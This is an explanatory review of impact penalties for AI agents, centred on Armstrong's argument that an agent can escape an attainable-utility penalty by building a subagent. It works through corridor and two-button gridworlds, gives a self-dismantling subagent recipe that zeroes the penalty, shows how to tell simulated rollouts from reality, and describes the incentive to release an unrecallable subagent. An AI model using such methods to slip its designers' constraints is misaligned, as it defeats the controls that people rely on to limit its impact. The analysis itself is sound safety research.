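# Subagents that escape impact penalties, compared with redundancy that dilutes responsibility

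## Impact penalties, responsibility measures and subagents

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much its behaviour changes the world or its own abilities. Designers use it to try to keep an agent with an incomplete or mistaken goal from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. A responsibility measure scores how answerable an agent is for a particular outcome, and designers could subtract that score from the reward as well.

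Impact penalties and responsibility measures both have a weakness when the agent does not act alone. An agent under an impact penalty can build a subagent, a system that it makes or starts and that then acts on its own, and the penalty may not cover what the subagent does. An agent under a responsibility measure can lower its share of responsibility by arranging for an outcome to have several causes, each sufficient by itself. Below, "builder" means the agent that makes a subagent and is subject to the penalty or the measure.

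### An agent, a door and a vase

Research on impact penalties grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts for 0.9³ = 0.729.

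Suppose a robot earns a one-time reward of 1 for reaching a door, and a vase stands on the square in front of the robot. The door is three steps away through the vase and five steps away around it. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the best policy from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, stepping forward has a Q-value of 0.9³ = 0.729, and stepping aside has one of 0.9⁵ = 0.590. The robot can also do nothing for one step, which is called a no-op. This has a Q-value of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, because the robot loses one step and then walks through the vase anyway. Because the reward function has no term for vases, stepping forward has the highest Q-value, and the robot breaks the vase.

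### Why designers wanted a penalty on impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a similar vase example. A designer who has thought of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the room also has sockets to short out and walls to damage, and no designer can list everything. A reward function that covers only a small part of a large environment in effect assigns no value to the rest, so the agent may wreck it for a tiny gain on its task.

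Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general, but recognised that the naive version fails. If the penalty grows with the distance between the present state and the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop others from changing things too. Measuring change against what would have happened had the agent behaved passively seemed better to them. They also suggested penalising influence, meaning what an agent is in a position to do, whether or not it does it. For example, they would rather a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it will never use the water there.

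Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had already described low-impact AI in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a manuscript dated 2015. They wrote the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u represents the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is a weight. A powerful system whose goal is to make paperclips might use the whole Earth to make them. With a working R, it would make a few more paperclips and otherwise take no disruptive action.

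One of their candidates for R is nicknamed "twenty billion questions". Designers describe the world by an enormous number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference, for any set of values of these variables, between its probability given that the AI is on and its probability given that the AI was never switched on. They reasoned that an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of those variables.

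*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures impact by which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state; gains do not count. Breaking a vase cuts off every state that contains the intact vase, and breaking a hundred vases cuts off many more. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

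### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, moved from states to goals. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the expected discounted reward it could collect if it pursued that goal optimally from now on. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) takes a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task, and penalises an action for shifting the agent's attainable utility on any of them:

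Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, no-op)|, summed over the auxiliary rewards R.

Because of the absolute value, the measure penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then disabling the switch raises the agent's attainable utility for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

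As an example of the formula, suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, each worth 1, once. One is to fill the vase with water, which takes one step, and the other is to reach a window four steps behind the robot.

| Action | Q for filling the vase | Q for reaching the window | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.9² = 0.810 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0 |
| Step aside | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 | 0.081 + 0.059 = 0.140 |
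| Step forward, breaking the vase | 0 | 0.9⁶ = 0.531 | 0.810 + 0.059 = 0.869 |

Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by the sum of the no-op Q-values (here 1.400), multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result from the task reward. At their default weight of 0.67, the robot loses 0.416 for breaking the vase and 0.067 for stepping aside. The shortcut gains only 0.139 in task reward (0.729 − 0.590), so the robot now goes round the vase. (The small penalties on the later steps of each route do not change which route scores higher.) The penalty for doing nothing is zero in every state, which matters a good deal once there is a subagent.

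AUP and relative reachability both depend on what one particular agent could do. Naiff and Goel (2023) call such measures indexical in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. Twenty billion questions instead evaluates the state of the world, regardless of who brought it about.

### Two baselines

Each of these measures compares the world with an alternative, and the choice of alternative changes the agent's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant to show the problem with choosing the starting state. A dish moves along the belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with a relative-reachability or AUP penalty takes the dish off the belt.

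The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. It solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats in that world too, but it creates another. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an agent that saves it keeps incurring a penalty for the difference. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back after collecting the reward. Agents in experiments by Krakovna and colleagues did this under several variants of the penalty.

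The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The term Q_R(s, no-op) in the AUP formula uses this kind of baseline. A penalty based on it counts each effect once, when the agent acts, so undoing the effect later does not cancel the penalty. However, it can miss delayed effects. For example, a vase that the agent sets on a conveyor belt may break later but is still whole after one step. Researchers address this with inaction rollouts, in which the agent simulates several steps of doing nothing after the action and after the no-op, and compares the results.

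Even with rollouts, an agent may fail to prevent a side effect it has set in motion. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open a door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes a broken vase and the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door. They recommend the inaction baseline for this reason. Turner disagrees in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a plain-language account of the AUP experiments, where he thinks the stepwise baseline is probably correct for near-term agents. Both baselines have faults, and people still build on the stepwise one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human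 Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, adopts it along with a similar difference of Q-values.

### What the early experiments tested

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet unrelated to its task. An ordinary agent failed the tests with the crate, the person and the switch. AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts passed all five. Relative reachability, run with the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, failed the tests with the off-switch and the vase, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their design choices. AUP worked even though they generated its auxiliary rewards at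 random. They used thirty by default, but five were enough.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A small change can set off a long chain of others. The agent earns reward for making or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score counts the damage to green patterns that its reward ignores. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On the easiest building task, AUP's side effects were 28% of those caused by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On a more crowded version they were 63%, and AUP also earned less reward. On a task with randomly spawning cells they were 39%,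 and AUP earned 111% of the reward. On the removal task, AUP reduced side effects by only a quarter.

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about what counts as damage. They don't show how the penalty handles subagents, because none of these environments let the agent build another agent. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the only actions were four moves and the no-op. In SafeLife, the agent could move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing, and version 1.0 had no multi-agent tasks. A pattern of cells that keeps spreading after the agent has left is perhaps the nearest thing to a subagent in either set of tests, though it has no goal or policy. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) argued that subagents defeat AUP. He worked through an example by hand, using a gridworld where one robot can assemble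 another.

A 2021 note in *Attainable Utility Preservation* (AUP) concedes a related limitation. An agent's auxiliary values reflect side effects when it physically handles the things around it, but they may not reflect effects on the far side of the world. The method is still in use. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of AUP one of five parts of the utility of an agent meant to accept correction and shutdown. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the future options AUP protects are the agent's own.

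### Charging an agent for its share

Wainwright and Eckersley remarked that measuring side effects properly would require theories of causality and moral responsibility, including responsibility in dealings with other agents. They set that problem aside and used a rule of thumb. One could instead use a theory of responsibility to penalize an agent for its share of responsibility for a bad outcome, rather than for how much it has changed the world.

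*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the utility of an action as its outcome minus a weight times its harm rate, where the harm rate compares the action with a reference action. For example, surgery on an early-stage patient may compare badly with a less invasive treatment. The formula has only one decision-maker, so it does not cover how to divide responsibility among several.

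The simplest test of responsibility is counterfactual dependence: an agent is responsible for an outcome if it would not have happened but for the agent's act. Suppose Ana bolts the front door and Carla cannot get in. If Ana had not bolted the door, Carla would have got in, so by this test Ana is responsible for Carla being locked out.

Now suppose the door has two bolts. Ana slides the top one, Ben slides the bottom one, and either is enough to keep Carla out. If just one of them had done nothing, Carla would still be outside. This is called overdetermination, which means that the outcome has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them does not prevent it. On the but-for test, neither Ana nor Ben is responsible, which is hard to accept because together they locked her out. A graded measure, such as the one that the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised,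 gives each of them a partial share of the responsibility instead. But if Ana expects a penalty in proportion to her share, she has a reason to make sure that somebody slides the other bolt, because that reduces her share.

Does the same flaw let a subagent escape an impact penalty and a redundant cause dilute responsibility? Would one repair fix both problems?

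## How a subagent escapes an attainable-utility penalty

Under AUP with the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent incurs no penalty when it does nothing, whatever is happening around it. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent could exploit this by building a subagent in a way that incurs no penalty, then doing nothing while the subagent does the task with as much power as it can get.

Armstrong worried as early as 2015 that subagents are hard to rule out, because an agent can exploit any gap in the designer's definition of one. In early 2020 he applied this concern to AUP in a series of posts. *Appendix* gives a worked example, and *In theory* gives a general method for creating a subagent that the penalty does not register.

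### The teleporter corridor

A robot stands at one end of a very long corridor, with a blue button at the other end. The task reward is 1 when a robot stands on the blue button. The robot can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, handle anything in the eight squares around it, or do nothing. Every three squares, the top wall has an alcove containing a glowing square, recessed alternately by one square and by two. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

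The designer wants the robot to reach the blue button without gaining the power to teleport, so AUP is given a single auxiliary reward, which is Ω if the robot is ever on the red button. The red button is cut off from the corridor, so the robot can only get there by teleporting. If the nearest glowing square is k moves away, the best plan for reaching the red button is to walk to that square and teleport on the next move. The robot's attainable utility for the red button is therefore Ωγ^(k+1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and Ω = 100, it is 65.6 at three moves from a glowing square, 72.9 at two moves, 81 at one move and 90 on the square itself.

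The robot starts two moves away. Stepping closer incurs a penalty of 81 − 72.9 = 8.1, and stepping further away incurs 72.9 − 65.6 = 7.3. (These figures compare the resulting states. The Q-value form of the penalty counts from one step earlier, which multiplies each figure by another 0.9 but doesn't affect the argument.) The whole task is worth only 1, so neither step is worth taking. The robot can still reach the blue button without any penalty by staying exactly two moves from a glowing square throughout. Its path zigzags because it walks right beside the wall under a deep alcove and one square further out under a shallow one. It never learns to teleport, which would have incurred a penalty of 8.1 + 9 = 17.1.

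So far the penalty has worked, partly because of the layout. If the glowing squares were only at the two ends of the corridor, almost every step would change the distance to the nearest one, and a large Ω would stop the robot from setting off at all.

### Building a second robot

Now suppose the parts for a second robot are within reach. The builder assembles them on a square to its side. While it works, it is still two moves from a glowing square, and walking there itself is still as quick as any other way to reach the red button. The half-finished robot doesn't shorten or block that route. The builder's attainable utility stays at 72.9 throughout, so the penalty stays at zero.

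Once the subagent is running, the builder does nothing for ever. At each later step its penalty is

|Q_R(s, no-op) − Q_R(s, no-op)| = 0,

and this holds in every state s, including all the states that the subagent brings about. The subagent walks to the glowing square in two moves and teleports to the blue button on the third. Any robot on the button will do, so the builder gets its reward. If the reward required the builder to be there in person, Armstrong answered a commenter, the subagent could carry it there after suitably crippling it.

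Suppose that building the subagent takes 10 turns and the zigzag walk takes 30. Walking is worth 0.9³⁰ = 0.042, and building is worth 0.9¹³ = 0.254. Neither plan incurs a penalty, so the builder prefers to build the subagent, which is worth six times as much. In general, it will build whenever the walk takes over three turns longer than the building.

A robot that learns to teleport incurs no penalty for it. When a reader of *In theory* asked whether the problem was that large changes in Q_R(s, no-op) go unpenalised, Armstrong replied that the penalty applies to the difference between that quantity and Q_R(s, a), not to large changes by themselves. If the subagent walls up every alcove in the corridor, for example, the builder's attainable utility for the red button drops from 72.9 to 0 in both terms, so their difference is 0 and the idle builder incurs no penalty.

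According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in Armstrong's series, the only restriction left on the subagent is that it must not stop the builder from doing nothing. Even that can be relaxed, because if something makes doing nothing impossible, the builder can pace between two squares that are equally far from a glowing square. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the subagent can take the builder apart, with the builder's help. If it covers losses too, the subagent can first commit itself to teleporting to the red button if the builder ever asks. The builder never asks, but having the option keeps the builder's attainable utility up.

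A commenter on *Appendix* pointed out that the builder calculates its attainable utility by imagining its own goal switched to the auxiliary reward, while leaving the subagent's goal unchanged. The calculation treats the subagent as a predictable part of the environment, and the builder has chosen how the subagent will respond to the imagined switch. Armstrong agreed that this was part of the explanation.

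Turner accepted the example but wanted it made explicit that the builder can make requests of the subagent and can program it with any non-Markovian policy, meaning a rule that depends on past events as well as the present state. This implicitly enlarges the action space. Turner called the move valid, and Armstrong replied that it follows from being able to handle anything in the neighbouring squares. The assumption does limit which agents the example covers. The agents in Turner's gridworlds could not have done any of this, whereas Armstrong's builder is a competent engineer that can predict the subagent's behaviour exactly.

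### A recipe for any set of auxiliary rewards

The corridor has one auxiliary reward and a convenient layout. *In theory* drops both and asks how small the penalty for a cleverly designed subagent can be. To keep this apart from the trouble of assembling one, Armstrong assumes that the builder can make the subagent in a single action, "build". For software this is no longer much of an idealisation. Willison (2026), in *Changes to Subagents*, describes a coding agent that starts a subagent and pauses while it runs. (Pausing is, as it happens, what the builder does in the corridor.)

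On its first turn only, the subagent dismantles itself if the builder has started to maximise one of the auxiliary rewards. Otherwise it does whatever the builder designed it to do. This method needs three further assumptions.

The subagent can apply the rule only if it can see the builder's policy. One reader objected that this requires mind-reading, which the usual formalism doesn't allow because it places an agent's reasoning outside the world the agent acts on. Armstrong answered that the subagent doesn't need to know anything about the builder's mind. In a gridworld, the subagent can just be wired to get out of the way if the builder moves. The best route to a red button starts with a step towards it, so a builder that stands still is not maximising the reward associated with the button. This answer works in the gridworld, but it would fail for an auxiliary reward whose best policy begins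 with waiting. The builder would then have to show what it is doing in some other way.

The same reader thought the definition was circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which policy is best for the auxiliary reward, which in turn depends on the subagent's behaviour. But because the builder wrote the subagent's program, it can work out how the subagent would respond to each policy and choose the best one. The subagent can repeat the calculation to check.

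The subagent also has to be able to dismantle itself and leave the world as it would have been without it. If it goes free, its behaviour must not yield more of any auxiliary reward R than the builder could have had by doing nothing for a turn and then pursuing R itself. This last assumption is needed because Q_R(s, build) is defined by the best policy available after building. Without it, the builder might get the most R by holding back and letting the free subagent produce it by accident, and building would then count as a gain in ability.

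With these assumptions the derivation is short. After building, the builder can either pursue R, in which case the subagent dismantles itself, or do something else, in which case the subagent goes free. Pursuing R is worth Q_R(s, no-op), because the builder sets out one turn late in a world with no subagent in it, exactly as if it had spent that turn doing nothing. Doing something else is worth no more than that, by assumption. The better of the two is therefore worth Q_R(s, no-op), and

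Q_R(s, build) = Q_R(s, no-op).

The same is true for every auxiliary reward in the set, so the whole penalty is zero. On the next turn the builder does nothing. The subagent sees that the builder is not maximising any auxiliary reward and begins to act freely. The penalty stays at zero from then on because the builder remains idle.

In the corridor, doing nothing for one turn and then heading for the red button takes four steps, so Q_R(s, no-op) = 100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.6. The price of building depends on what the subagent would do if the builder headed for the button:

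| What the subagent would do | Steps to the red button, including the building | Q_R(s, build) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle itself | 4 | 65.6 | 0 |
| Help, saving the builder a step | 3 | 72.9 | 7.3 |
| Get in the way, costing the builder a step | 5 | 59.0 | 6.6 |

The penalty for building the subagent comes entirely from how the subagent would behave if the builder headed for the button. The builder never does so, and it can freely specify the subagent's behaviour in that case.

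Self-dismantling is the simplest way for a subagent to bring the penalty to zero, but other ways exist. Armstrong notes that any subagent will do if it would help or hinder the builder by the right amount, and that it would be surprising if the range from most to least helpful did not include a point equal to having no subagent. Steps come in whole numbers, but the penalty uses expected values, so the subagent can randomize between helping and hindering. A subagent that would help with a probability of about 0.47 and hinder otherwise also gives 65.6. The subagent can see which reward the builder is pursuing, so it has to balance help and hindrance for only one reward at a time.

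Flo, who summarised the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that such a subagent would be as free as Armstrong claimed. Having to keep the builder's attainable utilities level might constrain it quite tightly. For instance, weakening the builder should carry a large penalty unless the subagent could reverse it. Armstrong first replied that the subagent has the same goal as the builder, including the penalty, but that the penalty refers to the builder's abilities. The subagent can therefore become powerful itself and, where necessary, correct the penalty by strengthening or weakening the builder. This doesn't really answer Flo, because making those corrections could still be a heavy burden. Armstrong's second reply does answer the objection, by pointing to the recipe in *In theory*, under which the subagent has to satisfy a condition only on its first turn.

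### Why the behaviour has to come first

A builder that can't make a subagent in one action can incur a penalty at the intermediate stages. Suppose it first builds a capable general-purpose robot, intending to program it later. If the builder switched to an auxiliary reward just before programming the robot, it would program the robot to serve that reward instead. Having the robot therefore raises the builder's attainable utility, perhaps for every reward in the set, and the penalty includes that increase.

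*In theory* therefore has the builder design the right policy first and then build the subagent around it. In a later gridworld, Armstrong has the builder assemble the robot without legs, program it, and only then attach the legs. The programming should come as early as possible and be hard to undo, because the penalty depends on what the builder could do. If the robot were nearly complete and still easy to reprogram, the builder could change the program and then finish the robot.

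Naiff and Goel's review sets a similar condition, that a subagent gets around the restrictions only if the builder does not control it once it begins to act. Otherwise the subagent's actions are in effect the builder's own, and the builder can reach anything the subagent can reach by giving it an order. To escape the penalty this way, an agent has to give up some control over the subagent, although it still decides beforehand what the subagent will do.

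### Penalties that look several steps ahead

Everything so far assumes a penalty without inaction rollouts. Such a penalty measures the builder's abilities only immediately after its action. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a commenter, apparently Krakovna, objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts was hardly worth discussing because it misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents.

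Rollouts do catch a subagent that restrains itself for only one turn. In the rollout, the builder builds the subagent, waits for, say, five turns, and then pursues the auxiliary reward. By then the subagent has seen the builder idle and begun to act freely. If it has walled up the alcoves, the builder's attainable utility for the red button is 0, compared with 72.9 in the rollout without a subagent, and building the subagent is penalized for the difference.

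To get around this, Armstrong considered rollouts in which the simulated agent follows any fixed policy, not necessarily doing nothing. As long as the builder follows the rollout policy, the subagent now keeps the builder's attainable utilities where they would be without it. Once the builder departs from that policy, the subagent does as it likes. Suppose the designer's rollouts have the agent pace left and right. When the builder considers building the subagent, it simulates itself pacing, so the simulated subagent keeps the attainable utilities unchanged and the penalty is zero. In reality the builder stands still, so the subagent can tell that it is not in the simulation and is free to act as it likes. Standing still adds no penalty because the builder's action is then the same as the baseline action, the no-op, and the same rollout follows both.

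The trick fails if the rollout policy is inaction, because an idle builder looks the same in reality as in the simulation. The subagent cannot tell which case it is in, so it has to behave well for as long as the builder is idle. The trick fails for the same reason if the rollouts use the builder's actual policy. The builder cannot escape the penalty by signaling to the subagent with a harmless movement, such as spinning on the spot. When the builder spins, the rollout that starts with a no-op contains a well-behaved subagent, and the rollout that starts with a spin contains an unrestrained one. The penalty is based on the difference between the two, so the builder incurs a penalty for spinning. Armstrong at first thought such a signal would work, but corrected the post after a reader spotted the mistake.

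Turner and colleagues used inaction rollouts in their gridworlds, so the result that the subagent has total freedom applies to a weaker penalty than the one they tested. Armstrong accepted that inaction rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does. Some restrictions on the subagent then survive. In the corridor, he said, they stop it from pressing the red button but not from learning to teleport.

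The objector also wanted the designer to choose auxiliary rewards that a subagent is bound to trigger. On this account, the corridor builder escapes the penalty under rollouts because the auxiliary reward counts only the builder's own visits to the red button and the subagent never goes there. If the reward counted any robot's visit and the subagent did press the button, the rollout would include that press and the builder would be penalized. A designer could also add a reward for being in any state other than the one just before the subagent exists, since the rollout without a subagent stays in that state and the rollout with one leaves it.

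Armstrong answered that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he thinks is probably impossible. The objector replied that it requires only a way to recognise the starting state, which seems right. But a reward of this kind responds to any lasting change, including changes made by useful work, so it discourages building a subagent no more than it discourages useful work.

### Whether the builder can get that far

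The recipe shows that an agent can have a subagent without incurring a penalty, but not whether a real agent could build one part by part without triggering the penalty along the way. Armstrong expected most of the discussion to centre on this question, and wrote in *In theory* that it is where his argument has "the most to criticise". He argues that an agent can do this in some situations and that nobody has proved it impossible in general, so a superintelligent agent should manage it in most situations.

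That argument is weak. The absence of an impossibility proof is only slight evidence that something is possible, and the corridor was designed to make building easy. The parts are at hand, and the builder has to hold only one auxiliary reward steady instead of Turner's thirty. Picking up a battery changes how well the builder could pursue every goal that a battery helps with, and a plan for building has to keep all of these changes small at every step.

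Flo raised a related difficulty. In a world with subagents, an agent's attainable utility may depend mostly on which subagents it could still build. Suppose there are parts for only one robot, and a specialist serving a single auxiliary reward is easier to make than a generalist. Before building, the agent could make a specialist for any reward in the set. Once it has used the parts on a generalist that serves its own task, it can no longer make any of those specialists, and the penalty could be high enough to rule the plan out. Armstrong replied that even if a typical subagent would have an impact, the builder only has to be clever enough to find one that doesn't. In theory, the self-dismantling design handles this case, because the subagent would return the parts if the builder ever wanted them. But it would have to return them promptly and undamaged, and building a subagent that does this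 is harder than specifying one.

Armstrong's better defence is that the penalty for building need not be zero, only lower than the penalty for the other ways of getting the task done. Suppose a corridor's only glowing square is near the start, and the blue button is twenty moves away in the other direction. As a robot walks to the button, its attainable utility falls from 72.9 to 100 × 0.9²³ = 8.9, and its penalties add up to 64. A clumsy builder that takes one step towards the glowing square to fetch a part, and one step back, incurs a penalty of 8.1 twice, or 16.2 in total. Doing nothing would incur a smaller penalty than either. But the designer wants the task done and will lower the weight on the penalty until walking is worthwhile, and at that weight building is worthwhile too.

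Armstrong's *In theory* argues that the penalty could even encourage the agent to build a subagent. Most actions affect many attainable utilities at once, and only crudely. An intelligent subagent could adjust them finely, so building one might be the best way to keep the penalty low.

The objector agreed that the comparison with other plans is what matters, and gave an example that supports Armstrong. In it, an agent drives a car along a winding road under a stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts. At each bend, the rollout for doing nothing ends in a crash, so turning the wheel counts as a large impact and the agent is penalised again. An inaction baseline would not penalise those turns. Since building a subagent in effect switches the agent to an inaction baseline, the agent can gain by letting the subagent drive. The objector regarded this as a general fault in inaction rollouts that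 needs fixing.

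## Which impact penalties a subagent defeats

AUP with a stepwise inaction baseline is one of many impact penalties. Whether a subagent defeats another depends on whether its measure is indexical, which baseline it uses, and whether it penalizes gains in ability, losses, or both.

Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability and AUP as two cases of one formula:

Penalty = Σ w · f(V(baseline state) − V(current state)).

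Each V is the agent's attainable utility for one goal, w is a weight, and f turns the difference into a penalty. Relative reachability uses one goal per state, reaching that state, and sets f(d) = max(d, 0), so it penalizes only losses. AUP uses the auxiliary rewards as goals and sets f(d) = |d|, so it penalizes gains too. A designer can combine either set of goals with either f. Both measures are indexical, because V depends on what one particular agent could do. Twenty billion questions has no V and is not indexical.

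### Measures of the state of the world

Under a stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts, a subagent defeats even twenty billion questions. Suppose a subagent crashes the Shanghai stock exchange while its builder stands idle. The builder did nothing at the latest step, so the crash is in the baseline as well. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, this is true of every measure of distance between the current state and the baseline state, because for an idle builder they are the same state. (In a world with chance events they can differ, but then the penalty partly measures how random the world is.)

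The inaction baseline removes this loophole for twenty billion questions. The penalty now compares the outcome with a world where the builder never acted, and standing idle later does not change that world. The crash therefore counts against the builder as if the builder had caused it directly. The builder can probably still make a subagent with little penalty, since assembling a robot in a closed room changes few of the variables, but it gains nothing by doing so. Armstrong allowed one exception, in which the subagent works somewhere so remote that its effects change none of the variables. But the builder could also go there itself, so the problem is the choice of variables.

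### The two-button world

Indexical measures are harder to judge under the inaction baseline. Armstrong analyzes them in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* with a gridworld that has a blue button and a red button. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on the blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. A robot can move one square horizontally or vertically, handle objects in the eight squares around it, speak, or do nothing. The parts for a second robot lie beside the builder.

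The builder starts 8 moves from the red button. Nothing happens in this world unless a robot acts, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state, and the baseline value is γ⁸, or 0.663 with γ = 0.95. Suppose for now that the penalty covers only gains in ability. A builder with no subagent then incurs a penalty of max(0, γ^d − γ⁸) at each step, where d is the number of moves between it and the red button.

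A short corridor reaches the blue button in 9 moves but passes beside the red button. On the square next to the red button, the builder's attainable utility is 0.95 and its penalty is 0.95 − 0.663 = 0.287. The penalties on the way to that square total 1.09, more than the whole task is worth if the penalty weight is 1. The builder can instead take a winding corridor that never comes within 8 moves of the red button. A one-way door in front of the blue button keeps the last few squares safe, because once through it the robot can't turn back towards the red button. The detour takes 28 turns and incurs no penalty, so it is worth 0.95²⁸ = 0.238.

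A subagent can take the short corridor without causing any penalty, because the penalty depends only on what the builder could do. Even when the subagent is one move from pressing the red button, the builder is still 8 moves away. Once the subagent is running, the plan is worth 0.95⁹ = 0.630. If building takes b turns, the whole plan is worth γ^(b+9), which is more than the γ²⁸ from walking whenever b is less than 19. A builder that needs 10 turns gets 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377, more than 1.5 times what it would get by walking.

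The builder can avoid a penalty during construction, much as it does under the stepwise baseline, by programming the subagent to wait until the builder is clearly not heading for the red button.

If Armstrong removes the one-way door, the end of the winding corridor also comes within 8 moves of the red button. The builder then incurs a penalty whichever way it walks, so it can still do the task without a penalty only if it stays at the start and sends a subagent.

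### From "do not gain the power" to "do not do"

The penalty still partly constrains the subagent. Suppose the red button is in the middle of the short corridor, so any robot taking that route has to step on it. As the subagent walks towards the button, the builder's best plan for getting the auxiliary reward is to stand still and wait. The builder's attainable utility therefore rises from 0.95⁷ = 0.698 to 1, and the penalty reaches about 0.3. If the weight on the penalty is high, the builder will send the subagent the long way round instead. The subagent can still walk close to the red button on that route, whereas the builder would incur a penalty for doing so.

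The reason is general. Attainable utility is the most that the builder could get, over all the policies it could follow, and one of those is the policy it actually follows. So for any auxiliary reward,

(value under the builder's actual policy) − (baseline value) ≤ (attainable utility) − (baseline value).

A penalty that keeps the right-hand side small also keeps the left-hand side small. But the left-hand side covers only what the subagent will bring about while the builder does nothing, not what it could bring about if it chose to. As a result, a penalty on gaining the power to do something becomes a penalty only on doing it.

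Armstrong shows how much weaker the new rule is by changing the auxiliary reward so that it is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then walk straight over the button if it pauses there for one extra turn. The builder cannot do the same, because its attainable utility is what it would get by trying to earn the auxiliary reward. A builder that was trying to earn it would not pause, so its penalty rises as it approaches the button.

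How much the weaker rule restrains a subagent depends on the auxiliary rewards. Almost any gain in power would disturb the variables in twenty billion questions, but AUP's auxiliary rewards need not be that sensitive. Armstrong expects a subagent could usually become very powerful before it raised any of them noticeably. That seems plausible for rewards like the red button, which concern one object in one place. It is less clear for a large set of rewards that respond to many features of the world, because a subagent doing a lot of work would probably raise some of them by accident.

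### Giving up control

The builder escapes the penalty only if the subagent does not take orders. If the subagent is beside the red button and will obey a shout of "go south", the builder can get the auxiliary reward in one turn by shouting. The builder's attainable utility is then 0.95 and its penalty is 0.287, the same as if it were standing there itself. To avoid this penalty, an obedient subagent would have to take the winding corridor.

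This gives the builder a reason to release a system that it cannot recall. In this respect, the designer is worse off than with no penalty on gains, because without the penalty the builder would have no reason to prefer a subagent that ignores instructions.

### Penalties on lost ability

A penalty on losses has the opposite effect. Armstrong moves the red button to the middle of the winding corridor, 15 moves from the builder, so the baseline value is 0.95¹⁵ = 0.463. The builder now incurs a penalty whenever it is more than 15 moves from the red button. It can take the winding corridor without a penalty, or stay where it is and send a subagent down the short one.

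Sending a subagent does not let the builder escape the penalty, because the builder has not lost any ability and can still walk to the red button in 15 moves. If the subagent walled off the button, the builder's attainable utility would fall to 0, and it would incur a penalty of 0.463 at every step from then on. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the idle builder would have incurred no penalty.

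To test the penalty properly, Armstrong supposes that there is only one set of legs. The builder has to give its own legs to the subagent, after which it cannot reach the red button by itself. If the subagent acts independently, there are two possibilities:

- The subagent does not go to the red button within 15 turns. The builder can't get there either, so it has lost ability and incurs a penalty.
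- The subagent does go to the red button within 15 turns. The builder has no penalty on the way, because it can get the auxiliary reward by waiting. But the reward is available only once, so the builder's attainable utility then drops to 0 and stays there, while the baseline value remains at 0.463.

The builder can avoid both penalties by making a subagent that obeys it. As long as it could order the subagent onto the red button in time, it has kept its ability, even if it never gives the order. The subagent can then walk past the red button on its way to the blue one. But the penalty still works as intended, since the builder and the subagent together can do what the builder could do alone.

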